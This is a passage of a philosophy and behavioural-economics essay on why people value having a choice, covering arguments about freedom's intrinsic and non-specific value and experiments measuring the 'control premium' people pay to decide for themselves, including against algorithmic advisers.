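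To support this answer, Scanlon appeals to *generic* reasons, which people have because of general characteristics they share. People in general have reason to want a warning, since it usually keeps them safe. But this warning did the curious woman no good, because it drew her to the site. Voorhoeve accepts that officials cannot investigate everyone's personality, but in this case they already know that one person will react this way, and he sees no excuse for ignoring that.

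Scanlon later compared the warning to a vaccine that works for 95% of people, where nobody can find out beforehand whom it will fail. The vaccine lowers everyone's risk, so we can say it protected even those who fall ill. Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, thinks the curious woman's warning is more like a vaccine that always prevents the disease but causes fatal suicidal thoughts in 5% of those who take it. Those 5% could fairly complain that it did not improve their situation. People like the curious woman are easy to find. Stemplowska cites a report that hundreds of people ignored widespread warnings and stood on Sydney's beaches to watch for a tsunami due from Chile, and that some swam out towards it.

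She also questions the comparison. If a random 95% of people receive a perfect vaccine and the rest a placebo, Scanlon holds that the placebo group had no protection, but before the draw each of them had the same 95% chance of protection as under the other scheme. Scanlon answers that natural chances differ morally from artificial ones, but he concedes that this is controversial, as Chau (2024) notes in *Commentary on "Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice"*.

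Scanlon can also say that the curious woman's fate at least depended on who she was. Stemplowska doubts that this is much consolation. She imagines being in Pompeii the day before the eruption, when someone can offer her either a horse, which she will fall from and die, or shelter in a bath house, where the volcano will kill her. It is not clear that dying through her own bad riding would be better or leave her with less to complain of. Besides, Scanlon wrote that people's reasons for wanting a choice in the waste case are purely instrumental. If so, he cannot easily defend the warning by pointing to how well the result reflects who the curious woman was.

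The Forfeiture View handles Voorhoeve's two campaigns, since only the man on his walk can complain. But Voorhoeve rejects it too, because of a further case. Suppose the town could instead dig under a cover, so that anyone exposed would merely cough for a week. The cover would hide the work, so the curious woman would stay at home, but the man would not get the warning and would catch the cough. On the Forfeiture View, only the man would have a complaint, so the town should prefer to warn everybody and leave the site uncovered, even though the woman would then be disabled for life to spare him a cough.

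Voorhoeve proposes that we judge an informed and capable person's situation by the outcomes open to her and by how likely she is to choose well among them. If someone could not reasonably have avoided the harm, he thinks we should look only at how that person ends up. This view supports the standard warning over the vivid one, because a chance to avoid lung damage is better than none. It also supports the cover, because a serious danger of choosing badly is worse than a cough.

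Voorhoeve leaves symbolic value out of the comparison, but symbolic value limits how far a town should go to protect people from themselves. The cover protects the curious woman without singling her out. If the town instead posted guards outside the homes of residents it considered impulsive, she would be just as safe but could reasonably object. Scanlon gives a related reason for leaving some risks to individuals, which is that we do not want the trouble of supervising other people's choices and do not want them to supervise ours.

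Olsaretti (2013), in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, questions whether Scanlon has a real alternative to forfeiture. She argues that his account, in its most distinctive form, can justify only a restricted class of the burdens people are left with. If he expands it to cover more burdens, it is no longer clear how it differs from a plausible version of the Forfeiture View. Scanlon (2013), in *Reply to Serena Olsaretti*, responds by restating how the value of choice is meant to help justify principles and institutions.

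The difference between the two views depends partly on how we define forfeiture. Olsaretti takes the familiar view to be that people may have to bear certain burdens if, and only if, they actively chose them. The man who forgot the warning is then a counterexample, provided we agree that he is responsible. Voorhoeve reads the view as giving only a sufficient condition, so someone can also lose his complaint through negligence, and the man is no longer a counterexample. Scanlon's 1986 lectures suggest a difference that remains on either definition. On the Forfeiture View, the conditions under which someone chooses matter only because they affect whether the choice is voluntary. For Scanlon they matter in their own right, so a fully voluntary choice may not be enough if other people could easily have given the chooser a better situation.

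### Whether a pretence or a courtesy would do as well

If a choice gets its symbolic value from the message it conveys, pretending to offer one might seem to work just as well. The doctor could ask the patient which antibiotic she prefers and then prescribe the one he had already picked, and she would go home feeling respected. A pretence has no instrumental value, however. In one of Stemplowska's vaccination schemes, for example, some people receive a dose as a gesture even though the vaccine is known not to help them.

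Walker insists that patients need a "genuine opportunity" to choose. A doctor who will act on a patient's choice only if he approves of it, or of how she reached it, is still judging her incompetent. The same is true of anyone who decides at his own discretion which options another person has. Scanlon's definition supports this, because it refers to the judgment that a missing choice reflects. Pretending to offer a choice hides the doctor's judgment from the patient but doesn't change it. If she finds out, she will probably be angrier than if he had prescribed a drug without offering a choice, because he has also treated her as someone to be humoured.

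Parents use a milder version of this trick when they let a toddler choose between a red cup and a blue one so that he forgets to argue about bedtime. His choice of cup is real, but it does not give him the standing he wanted. Adults notice when an employer does the same thing by consulting them about the colour of the office walls but not about redundancies.

The objection is right that a pretence nobody discovers can preserve a person's standing in the eyes of everyone except the pretender. If the other people on the ward believe that the patient chose her antibiotic, they will not think less of her. She has therefore kept part of what she had reason to want, and on a theory that counted only her public reputation, she would have lost nothing.

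Another objection is that people can show respect in other ways. The doctor might explain his decision carefully, ask about her worries and address her as an equal. In a country where doctors always choose the antibiotic, patients would take these courtesies as full respect, and nobody would miss the choice. So perhaps we should change what people expect instead of giving them more choices.

An individual doctor cannot change the expectation that patients decide for themselves. If he lets every patient except one elderly woman decide, he implies that she is less competent, however courteous he is. Explaining to her kindly and at length why she alone will not decide may make this worse. But a whole society can change its expectations, and then the objection succeeds. If a law takes a choice away from everyone and people stop regarding that choice as a mark of competence, nobody loses symbolic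 value by lacking it. Kramer would still object that the law shows distrust, but his argument is open to a similar reply, because what counts as a sign of distrust also depends partly on convention.

The remaining versions of the status view hold that interference is wrong whatever it expresses. They do not depend on convention, but their defenders have to explain why respect for agents requires leaving a particular matter to them, when consulting them and giving their interests equal weight might be enough. This is easier to explain for marriage than for antibiotics. Even if everyone's parents arranged their marriages, so that no one was insulted by comparison with her neighbours, a person would still have strong instrumental and demonstrative reasons to want to choose her own husband.

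## Whether freedom is valuable for its own sake

A woman may want to choose her own husband for instrumental, demonstrative or symbolic reasons. These are all reasons to want this particular choice, and none of them implies that more freedom in general would be good for her, whatever the extra options were. Yet people often talk as if it would be, for example when they say that one country is freer than another and count this in its favour.

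### Specific and non-specific value

The political philosopher Ian Carter calls the value of being free to do a particular thing *specific*. The freedom to see a doctor has specific value because doctors cure people. Freedom has *non-specific* value if having it is also good regardless of what one is free to do. In his article *The independent value of freedom* (1995) and his book *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter argued that freedom has non-specific value.

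Carter told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that he began by asking why anyone would want to know how much freedom people have. If the freedoms to speak, worship and travel mattered only for what they let people do, we could assess them one at a time, and the total would be of no interest. He concluded that anyone who demands equal liberty, or the most extensive liberty for all, assumes that freedom is valuable as such. He also concluded that we must judge how much freedom a person has without considering how good her options are, because otherwise we would only be adding up the value of the options and calling the result freedom.

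Freedom as such could be valuable in four ways. It would be *unconditionally* valuable if it were good to have no matter what resulted from it. Carter's case does not need this claim, since he accepts that a person can be better off overall with less freedom, as Gerald Dworkin's cashier is without the key to the safe. Freedom as such would be *intrinsically* valuable if it were good for its own sake, even if other things could outweigh it. It would be *instrumentally* valuable if having more of it tended to do good whichever options it consisted of, and *constitutively* valuable if it were part of something else valuable, perhaps agency.

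Freedom can have non-specific value without being good for its own sake. A government may fund basic research only for the inventions it produces, and still want more research without knowing which projects will lead to them. Someone could value freedom in the same way.

### Not knowing which options will matter

Mill argued that society learns from people who try new ways of living, which suggests that freedom is valuable for its effects. The economist Friedrich Hayek developed the point in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960). He thought that most of the benefits anyone gets from freedom come from what other people do with theirs. Someone who could never run a laboratory or start a business still gains from living among people who are free to. Nobody can tell in advance who will discover something useful, so we cannot get the same benefits by giving freedom only to those who will.

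Carter makes a similar argument about a single person's life. Our future desires are to some extent radically indeterminate, so more freedom makes it more likely that we will be able to satisfy them. Suppose that one of 200 occupations would suit a child much better than the others, and nobody has any idea which. If 50 of them will be open to her, she has a one in four chance of being able to take the right one. Each additional occupation raises her chance by half a percentage point, whichever occupation it is. So we have a reason to want more occupations open to her, whatever they are.

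The diner did not know which dish she would want, but she could list her moods and work out what each dish added to the menu, so each dish had a specific value for her. Carter's argument depends on a deeper ignorance, in which people cannot tell which options are useful.

People can partly predict which options will prove valuable. Parents can be fairly sure that their daughter will not thrive as a lighthouse keeper, though they may be wrong, and no parent in 1975 could have listed website design among her possible careers. The more often people misjudge which options will prove valuable, the more reason they have to want freedom in general and not just the options they think will be useful.

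This argument gives freedom non-specific value only as a means. Hayek wrote that there would be little case for liberty if people knew everything, including their own future wants. The argument also does not make every option valuable, because we know quite well what would happen if anyone were free to set off bombs. But Carter's claim is about the overall amount of freedom, which a law against bombs probably increases, since the victims of an explosion lose all their other options.

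### Responsibility for what one turns down

Hurka offers a route to intrinsic value in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987). Suppose that two people do the same thing. One chose it from ten options, while the other could do nothing else. Hurka argues as follows:

1. The person with ten options is responsible for doing what she did, and also for not doing the other nine things. The other person is responsible only for what he did.
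2. Being an agent means making a difference to the world through one's own decisions, so someone who is responsible for more is more of an agent.
3. Agency is good in itself.
4. So it is better, other things being equal, to choose from ten options than to do the same thing with no alternative.

The first step fits the case of Bob, who was not to blame for failing to call the police when every telephone was out of order. Hurka's point is also about what people don't do, so it does not depend on whether responsibility for an action requires alternatives.

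Cote (2021) points out in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* that if freedom is good in itself, it can sometimes be better for someone to choose among things she likes less than to be given the thing she likes most without a choice. Gerald Dworkin finds this hard to believe, but Hurka accepts it, because only the person who chooses has an active role in shaping her life. This could help to explain why the diner orders for herself even though her friend would order about 1.15 points better.

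Hurka's appeal to responsibility does not explain enough. Scanlon would give up a lot to choose his wife's anniversary present and almost nothing to choose whether to wear a seat belt. In each case he could do some things and turn down others, so the value of responsibility as such should be similar. Hurka could answer that it is better to be responsible for important things than for trivial ones. That is plausible, but it makes the value of a choice depend on what the choice is about, which is specific value again.

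The number of rejected options also seems the wrong thing to count. A diner with a menu of 300 dishes does not become more of an agent by ignoring 299 of them. If we count only the dishes she considered, a short menu she reads carefully may be better than a long one she skims.

Cote revises the argument to deal with bad options. If a mugger makes someone choose between her money and her life, we excuse her for handing over the money because the alternative is so bad. Having that alternative does little to make her responsible for what she does. Cote therefore proposes that the intrinsic value of freedom depends on how different a person's options are, and on how far they would leave her responsible for her choice in a range of situations. This value is lowest when she has only one option. He thinks that even a terrible option is worth something, because in some situations it would leave her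 responsible.

Cote lets the quality of a person's options affect the intrinsic value of her freedom, but he does not say that bad options add less to how free she is. People disagree about whether more freedom is better, and he thinks they should be able to agree on how much freedom there is before arguing about that. Carter would welcome this, but by letting quality affect intrinsic value, Cote gives up part of the claim that freedom is valuable whatever it consists of.

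### Whether the word "freedom" adds anything

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about freedom in general. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) argued that people have rights to particular liberties, such as freedom of speech, but no right to liberty in general. A city does not violate anyone's rights by making Lexington Avenue one-way, although this stops people from driving up it. According to Dworkin, freedom of speech matters because of what is at stake in speech, and we can explain why restricting speech differs from restricting traffic without mentioning an overall quantity of freedom.

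Will Kymlicka also thinks that particular freedoms matter because of the projects they allow people to pursue. He objects that if freedom were valuable for its own sake, our lives would seem to get better the more choices we made. But a man who marries ten times does not have a better life than a man who has never had reason to doubt his first marriage. Carter replies that having a choice is different from making one. Both men may benefit from being free to divorce, even if only one of them ever does.

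Charles Taylor gave the best-known example in a 1979 essay. At the time, Albania had banned religion, while Britain allowed people to worship as they liked. But Albania had far fewer cars, and therefore fewer traffic lights. Taylor said that if we simply count the actions that the authorities prevent, Albania might be the freer country, because most people worship once a week at most but drivers in London stop at red lights many times a day. He thought this was absurd, and concluded that we have to consider how important the restricted actions are.

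A defender of Carter can reply that banning a religion probably restricts far more movement than traffic lights do, even if we give no weight to the importance of religion. A red light delays a driver for a minute and leaves nearly all her plans intact. To stop people practising a religion, a state has to close buildings, seize books, break up meetings and imprison priests, which prevents a great many other actions.

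This reply works for Albania, but not for every case. A law that bans a single sentence, such as "the president should resign", prevents very few physical movements, but is still worse than most parking rules. We can explain why only by appealing to what the sentence is for. Carter can accept this, because he thinks freedom has both kinds of value. He told Costella that measures based on the value of people's options are useful, but not really measures of freedom.

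He also thinks that Dworkin and Kymlicka reached their conclusion too quickly, because they considered only measures on which someone is freer the more valuable her options are. Such measures do make "freedom" redundant, because we could just talk about how valuable the options are. But a measure that ignored the value of the options would give us information that a list of valuable liberties does not.

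This shows that the idea of overall freedom would not be redundant if freedom had non-specific value, but not that freedom has such value. Dworkin could say that demands for "more freedom" are loose ways of demanding particular freedoms, and that we lose nothing if we stop making them. To answer him, Carter needs the arguments about ignorance and agency.

Kramer takes a middle position. He thinks that even the freedom to harm oneself has value, and he calls freedom's value *content-independent*, or roughly "non-specific". Some of his reasons concern trust and respect, while others, like Hurka's, concern people's power to refuse. But when he measures freedom, he gives options more or less weight depending on their value, counting only what they contribute to goods that freedom as such also serves. Carter objects that this restriction does not help, because the weights still depend on the value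 of being free to do particular things.

I think the disagreement is partly about which of our judgments a measure should respect.

Kramer's weights bring the results closer to the common judgment that a ban on worship takes away more freedom than a red light does. Carter can reply that this judgment is about the value of the freedom lost rather than its amount.

### Rotten oranges

Even if freedom in general is useful, some philosophers deny that it is good in itself. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, counts something as an option even if it is forced on a person, so someone with no choice has an option set with one member. He then asks what happens when we add options to a person's set that no rational person would prefer to those already in it.

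Suppose that someone's only option is to have an orange. First, we add two more oranges that are like it in every respect a rational person could care about. Gustafsson says that she has gained nothing of intrinsic value, because it would not be rational for her to prefer the new situation. Next, we let one of the added oranges rot and the other dry out. The only change is that two of her options are worse, so this cannot have given her anything of intrinsic value either. But she now has three different options instead of one. If freedom of choice were intrinsically valuable, he argues, this should have been an improvement.

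Cote rejects both steps. He thinks that even three identical oranges give her a tiny amount of freedom, because her life will go very slightly differently depending on which she takes. When two spoil, her options become more varied and she becomes responsible for more. She might take pride in choosing sensibly, since people often choose badly and are responsible when they do. He also doubts that any preference is irrational in itself, though he does not rely on this.

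His reply to the second step is the better one. If what matters is how different the options are, making some of them worse can increase that difference. But this has the odd consequence that we could do someone a small favour by spoiling two of her three oranges, so long as she has no other use for them. Cases like this make it hard to believe that adding *any* option is an improvement.

Someone who thinks freedom is intrinsically valuable could instead deny that every extra option adds value. Many people think that knowledge is good for its own sake, but not that we gain anything by learning how many blades of grass are in a field. Freedom may be similar. The rotten orange would then be no objection to freedom's intrinsic value, but we would have to accept that it matters which options people have.

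### Freedom as a condition of other things' value

Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, offers another explanation of why freedom seems to be good in itself. He starts with two contented communists in the 1970s. Vasilij lives in Moscow, where he has no alternative to supporting the Party. Rose lives in New York and spends her free time campaigning for communism, though she could have done many other things. Even if being a communist is a valuable option for both of them, and Rose's other options are neither good nor bad, most people would say that her life is better than his.

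Carter's view explains this judgment, because Rose has more freedom. But she also has other advantages. She could leave the party if she changed her mind, whereas Vasilij would be trapped, and she can show her commitment by staying. To test whether freedom itself makes the difference, we would have to imagine that neither will ever change their mind or care what their politics express, and then the judgment becomes much less certain.

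Pellegrino accepts the judgment but thinks that Carter's view gets other cases wrong. He compares three lives. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose parents put him in front of a piano before he could understand what it was, and he has never been able to imagine another life. Franz came to the violin late, by choice, and became an acclaimed performer. Wolfgang freely drifted from one failed project to another and has achieved nothing. If freedom were what mattered, Wolfgang's life would be as good as Franz's and better than Ludwig's, but it seems the worst of the three.

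This is a fair objection to the view that only freedom matters, but Carter does not hold that view. He can say that Wolfgang's freedom was good for him and that Ludwig's music was worth much more. Pellegrino also objects that, on Carter's view, two worthless options are as good as a valuable one and a worthless one. Carter can reply that the valuable option adds its own specific value.

A harder problem is what he calls the "liberal repugnant conclusion". Suppose that a valuable option is worth 10 points, and that each option after the first adds 0.1 points of freedom. Then 102 worthless options are worth 10.1 points, which is more than the valuable option on its own. However valuable an option is, enough worthless ones will be better. Carter could avoid this by limiting what freedom alone can contribute. If freedom could never add more than 5 points, no number of worthless options would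 outweigh the valuable one. He would have to explain why the thousandth option adds less than the second, but this seems reasonable when new options increasingly resemble old ones.

Pellegrino's own explanation is *holist*, meaning that the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values its parts have in other settings. Pleasure is usually good, but if a man enjoys hurting people, his pleasure makes what he does worse. Pellegrino thinks freedom similarly affects the value of other things without having any of its own. It makes Franz's music a greater achievement and Wolfgang's failure more of a waste. On this view, freedom is neither an end nor a means. It also differs from a part of something good, because it has no value of its own to contribute.

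Pellegrino's view often agrees with Carter's. He thinks it is better to have a valuable option and a worthless one than to have the valuable option alone, so he agrees that a worthless option can improve a person's situation. They disagree when none of the options is valuable. Carter still sees some good in having more worthless options, but Pellegrino does not.

Pellegrino and Carter also disagree about people who use their freedom badly. If Wolfgang would have wasted his life either way, Pellegrino's view implies that he would have been better off without the choice. Carter can say that having the choice was good for him, although he used it badly. People who think adults should be free to make their own mistakes may prefer Carter's answer, though they could also defend that freedom by appealing to respect, without claiming that it made Wolfgang's life better.

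### Endorsing a life one could have refused

Olsaretti argues that people need to be able to turn down a good life to benefit fully from it. She assumes a *hybrid* account of well-being, on which a person's life goes well only if she does things that are objectively good and also endorses them. Exercise, for example, makes a woman's life better only if she has a positive attitude to it. Suppose she enjoys cycling to work until her employer threatens to dismiss anyone who drives. She still cycles, but now mainly to keep her job, and if she comes to resent it, she benefits less from it than she did before.

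For Olsaretti, a person is forced to do something when she does it because she has no acceptable alternative. A woman who doesn't drive because she would lose her job is forced in this sense if losing the job is unacceptable, even though she could still drive. The same reasoning applies when an option is removed altogether. People may resent a family gathering more, for example, if someone has locked the door. But people often endorse things they have no choice about. Most would still be glad to be alive if they could not kill themselves. The argument therefore supports many freedoms to go without good things, but not every freedom. It does not show that freedom has non-specific value, meaning value beyond that of the particular things people are free to do.

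The argument from endorsement makes freedom valuable as a means to endorsement, not as an end. Endorsement may depend on believing that one is free rather than on being free. The man in Locke's example gladly stayed in a locked room, and as long as he did not try the door, the lock did not make his stay any worse. A defender of the argument can reply that people usually find out when they are unfree, and that a decent government should not try to keep them from finding out. This is a good reason for governments to provide real freedom, but it depends partly on deception being wrong.

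Olsaretti adds that we can't tell whether people endorse what they do unless we know whether they had acceptable alternatives. This suggests an *epistemic* argument for freedom, one about what someone can know. If an official sees a man going to evening classes, she has more reason to think he values them if he could have stayed at home. The more alternatives people have, including bad ones, the more she can learn from their behaviour about how well their lives are going, without asking intrusive questions about their attitudes.

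If this works for any alternative, it gives freedom non-specific value, but only as a source of evidence, and that evidence is useful to the official, not necessarily to the man. Cote describes a parallel benefit for choosers themselves, whose options can teach them about their own preferences and so help them choose better. He calls this *diagnostic* value and classes it as specific value.

However, probably not every alternative provides evidence. Suppose that half of the people in a town value evening classes. If everyone has to attend, an official who sees someone there should think it 50% likely that he values them. Now suppose that people may stay at home, and that 90% of those who value the classes attend but only 30% of the others do. The official should now think it 75% likely that someone she sees there values them. If the town also lets people spend the evening standing in a cold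 pond, and nobody does, the probability is still 75%.

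## Experiments on what people give up to decide for themselves

The arguments about Rose, Vasilij and the rotten oranges depend on readers' judgments about imagined cases. Economists and psychologists have instead offered people real money to give up a decision. In a typical experiment, a participant can keep a decision or leave it to another person or a computer, and the experimenter knows what the participant can expect to earn either way. If she keeps the decision even though handing it over would pay more, the expected earnings she gives up are her *control premium*.

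The diner who orders for herself when her friend would do 1.15 points better is giving up those points to make the choice herself, unless she overrates her own ordering. So an experimenter needs to know what participants believe about their own abilities as well as what they choose.

### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz to separate the wish for control from overconfidence. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in a working version of *The Control Premium*, describe the procedure in detail. Their 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, took a quiz made up of logic puzzles, and each had an anonymous partner who took a different quiz. Most of them faced ten puzzles and went through three stages:

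1. A participant looked at each puzzle from both quizzes for 15 seconds. She then estimated the chance that she, or her partner, would later solve it.
2. She made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she solved a particular puzzle of her own, and the other paid $20 if her partner solved a particular one of his. She saw the two estimates she had given but not the puzzles.
3. Everyone took the quiz.

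Both bets paid the same prize, so a participant who cared only about money would pick the one she thought more likely to win, regardless of her attitude to risk. If she rated her own chance at 50% and her partner's at 60% but still bet on herself, she gave up $2 in expected winnings, a tenth of the $20 prize.

People with accurate beliefs who wanted only money would have bet on themselves half the time, but participants did so in 59.9% of their choices. They also overestimated themselves, and would have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time if they had always followed their own estimates. Overconfidence therefore explains about two-thirds of the excess, and the wish for control the rest. The wish for control had the most effect when participants gave up little money by following it. When their two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 65.8% of the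 time, compared with the 53.8% their estimates implied. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, almost everyone took the bet they thought more likely to win.

Owens and colleagues estimated how much people would pay for control by finding the point where they switched from one bet to the other. If someone bets on herself when she is 5 points behind her partner and on him when she is 15 points behind, her premium is estimated at the midpoint, 10 points, which is worth $2. The average premium was $1.19 by this method and $0.62 by a stricter one, which assigns no premium to anyone who never bet against her own estimates. These sums are roughly 15% and 8% of what participants could expect to earn from the bets. Under the stricter method, 45 of 69 people paid nothing for control, 18 paid $3.02 on average, and six paid to have their money depend on their partner.

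Owens and colleagues report a wider gap in the published article, where people bet on themselves 64.9% of the time against a predicted 56.4%. In the working version, 64.9% is the rate for a separate group of 22 people who saw the puzzles but did not estimate any chances. The researchers suspected that people bet on themselves less often when the screen shows their own estimates and those estimates favor the other bet.

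The correction for overconfidence may also be too large. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters sometimes drew a random percentage. If a participant's estimate of her own chance was higher than the number drawn, her payment depended on her own answer. Otherwise she got a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance, but would rather rely on herself than on a 65% ticket, should claim more than 65%. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* used a method of this kind and found that people reported beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true beliefs because they wanted control. At least 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence was deliberate. If the Delaware participants did the same, some of their apparent overconfidence was a wish for control.

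Another possibility is that people avoid betting on a stranger because they know less about him. Owens and colleagues gave some participants their partner's score on an earlier quiz, his estimate of his own chances and the share of previous participants who had solved his puzzle. With this information, the overall gap between people's bets and their estimates almost vanished, but the average premium calculated from individual switching points rose. The researchers attributed the difference between the two measures to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners against their own estimates. Only 26 people received the full information, so it is hard to be confident either way.

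Participants in this experiment solved the same puzzles whichever bet they made, so they did not choose whether to make a decision. They paid to have their earnings depend on what they did, which is close to what Scanlon means by having a choice, but they did not pay to select from a set of options.

### Refusing a better adviser

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) offered people a decision they could delegate. They analysed the choices of 50 people recruited through University College London. On each trial, a participant saw two coloured shapes and tried to pick the "better" one. In some blocks a correct pick earned £10 and a wrong one earned nothing, and in others a correct pick lost nothing and a wrong one lost £10. The experimenters told participants to look for the rule, if there was one, but there was none, and everybody was right half the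 time.

After 120 practice trials, participants could hand each new choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. They saw its success rate and fee before deciding. With £10 to win on a trial, an advisor that is right nine times in ten and charges £1 is worth about £8, while choosing for oneself is worth £5. Half the advisors offered better value than the participant's own picks and half offered worse, so someone interested only in money would have delegated half the time.

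Participants delegated on about 29% of trials. They kept the choice nearly half the time when delegating would have paid more, but delegated only about 5% of the time when choosing for themselves would have paid more. On average, the expected payoff from an adviser had to reach £8.15 before a participant was as likely to delegate as not, a premium of £3.15. On trials with money to lose, the adviser had to cut the expected loss from £5 to £0.82, a premium of £4.18.

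The participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. Allowing for this reduces the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. They actually lost less, about £0.70 a trial, because many of the advisers were either so good that participants used them or so poor that refusing them cost nothing.

The researchers found no significant difference between gains and losses on any of their measures, although it was not obvious beforehand that people would pay to choose between possible losses, since delegating can spare them the regret of picking wrongly. But individuals varied so much, particularly on losses, that the average premium is a poor guide to what a given person would pay.

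### Measuring the decision separately from its results

A participant who keeps a decision often faces different risks from one who delegates it, and may also care what the other person earns. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that takes both factors into account. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment and explained how it works.

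One player, the principal, starts with the right to make a decision and can pass it to another, the agent. The decision is a choice of one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is also the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Effort costs money, and only the player whose choices take effect pays for it. Both players choose a project and an effort level before knowing whose choices will count. The principal also sets the minimum effort the agent must have chosen for her to let him decide. If his effort is lower, her choices take effect.

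In one of the games, failure leaves each player with 100 points. The principal's favourite project pays her 220 if it succeeds, and the agent's favourite pays her 190. If she picks her own project and an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points, she has an even chance of ending with 195 or 75, an average of 135. If the agent decides, she pays nothing for effort, so she can expect about the same average once his effort reaches 39. Suppose she refuses to delegate unless his effort is at least 60. She is then treating an average of 154 from delegating as no better than 135 from deciding herself.

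She might demand 60 because of how she feels about risk or about the agent's earnings. So in the second part of the experiment, the researchers turn her two situations into lotteries with the same chances and the same payoffs for her and another player, but with no decision for anyone to make. They don't tell her that the lotteries come from her earlier choices. She states the smallest certain sum she would take in place of each. If she says 130 for the lottery that matches keeping the decision and 150 for the one that matches delegating, both numbers already reflect her feelings about risk and the other player's earnings. Since she was indifferent between keeping the decision and delegating, the right to decide must have been worth the 20-point difference to her.

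Bartling and colleagues found that their Swiss participants placed a positive value on deciding, which Ferreira and colleagues call economically meaningful. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, note that this value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were closer together. We would expect the opposite if principals were only protecting themselves against an agent who wanted something different. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the method depends on principals expecting the agent to choose his own favourite project. It also assumes that the effort principals ask for is the least they would accept. People who are used to bargaining may ask for more than that, although here asking for too much could only lose them a delegation they wanted.

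### What people are paying for

Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguish three reasons a person may want to decide for herself. She may value freedom, value power, or dislike interference. By their definitions, a player has freedom if her own outcome depends on her preferences, and power if the other player's outcome depends on them. She suffers interference if her outcome depends on the other player's preferences. A boss who makes every decision for a two-person firm has freedom and power and suffers no interference. If the two people divide the decisions between them, each has some freedom and some power and suffers some interference.

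In one experiment, a player bid for the right to make a choice that affected both her own and another player's earnings. If she lost, the other player made the choice. The experimenters varied how much freedom, power and protection from interference the right would bring. For example, the winner sometimes had two alternatives and sometimes only one. Someone who bid as much when there was only one alternative was not paying for the chance to choose. A separate game measured attitudes to risk, since a high bid also reduces uncertainty.

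On average, participants valued the right to decide at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst payoffs, beyond its effect on their earnings. Aversion to interference best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of them, depending on the analysis, and there was only weak evidence that people wanted freedom or power. Earlier experiments that Neri and Rommeswinkel discuss are consistent with this. People want better odds to trust another person than to rely on a chance device, and better odds when the other person understands the consequences and cares about them than when he acts blindly.

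Ferreira and colleagues reached a different answer by repeating the Swiss experiment in France and Japan with different kinds of agent. Some principals faced a human agent, as in the original, others faced a computer program, and a third group faced a program that made decisions on behalf of a person who only received the earnings. A principal who faces only a program has nobody to exercise power over and nobody who can interfere with her. If she still gives up money to decide, she must want to carry out her own decision, a motive the researchers call self-reliance. The extra money she gives up when the passive person is added measures how much she values power, and the further amount she gives up when a human agent decides measures how much she values avoiding interference.

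The premium appeared in both countries, so it was not unique to Switzerland. But self-reliance was the only motive with a statistically significant effect, although Ferreira and colleagues and Bartling and colleagues had all expected the other motives to matter.

The disagreement with Neri and Rommeswinkel may come from the order of events. Principals in the Swiss design settle on a project and an effort level before they learn whose choice will count, so delegating means abandoning a plan they have made. Neri and Rommeswinkel's players bid before they have decided anything. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the wish to carry out a decision already taken may crowd out the wish for independence. The London experiment is consistent with this, because participants saw the two shapes before they decided whether to delegate, and many had probably picked a favourite by then. If so, the premium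 should shrink when people hand over a decision before they have thought about it.

None of the experiments was well suited to studying the other reasons people want to choose. People express little about themselves by preferring a purple triangle, and anonymous players cannot lose standing with one another. Ferreira and colleagues warn that power may matter much more where it brings status and recognition. The premiums may therefore be smaller than what people would give up to choose a career or a husband.

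### When the delegate is a machine

People who pay to keep a decision from a computer cannot be paying to avoid another person's will. Participants paid to do this in London, where each adviser was an algorithm with a stated success rate, and in France and Japan, where the agent was a program. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly influence the predicted result.

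That finding suggests that letting people keep a little say can make delegation acceptable, since they will then hand over most of the work. It also makes it harder to see the premium as what people pay for a fixed amount of control. Someone who refuses to hand over a forecast, but gladly does so when she can adjust it by a few points, seems to care much more about having some part in the result than about how large that part is.

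These machines were very simple. The program in France and Japan always picked the project that paid its own side more, and set its effort at random. The London advisers drew on a pool of past decisions. None of them could ask the participant what she wanted, explain its choice or change it when she objected. An AI assistant that can do these things is more like the friend who knows the diner's tastes than like these programs. People might pay less to keep a decision from such an assistant, because they could direct it as it worked, or more, because it would come closer to having a will of its own. The experiments give a reason to expect some premium, but they don't show whether it would be larger or smaller.

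### Valuing something and its being valuable

When economists call the value of decision rights "intrinsic", they usually mean that it remains after subtracting expected earnings. Philosophers mean that something is good for its own sake. A premium can be intrinsic in the economists' sense even if people pay it for something that deciding leads to, such as enjoyment.

In the London experiment, a participant who delegated spent about two seconds looking at a message that the adviser was choosing. Over 120 trials, some people may have kept the choice because picking shapes was less dull, which would make choosing a means to a more pleasant experiment. Boredom does not explain the results in the Delaware or Swiss experiments, where everyone solved the puzzles or chose a project and an effort level whether or not their own efforts ended up counting. But a person might still expect to feel prouder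 of money she had won herself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that someone might prefer $100 from her own efforts to $110 from someone else's. If she wants the pride, then she values the pride for itself, rather than the choice.

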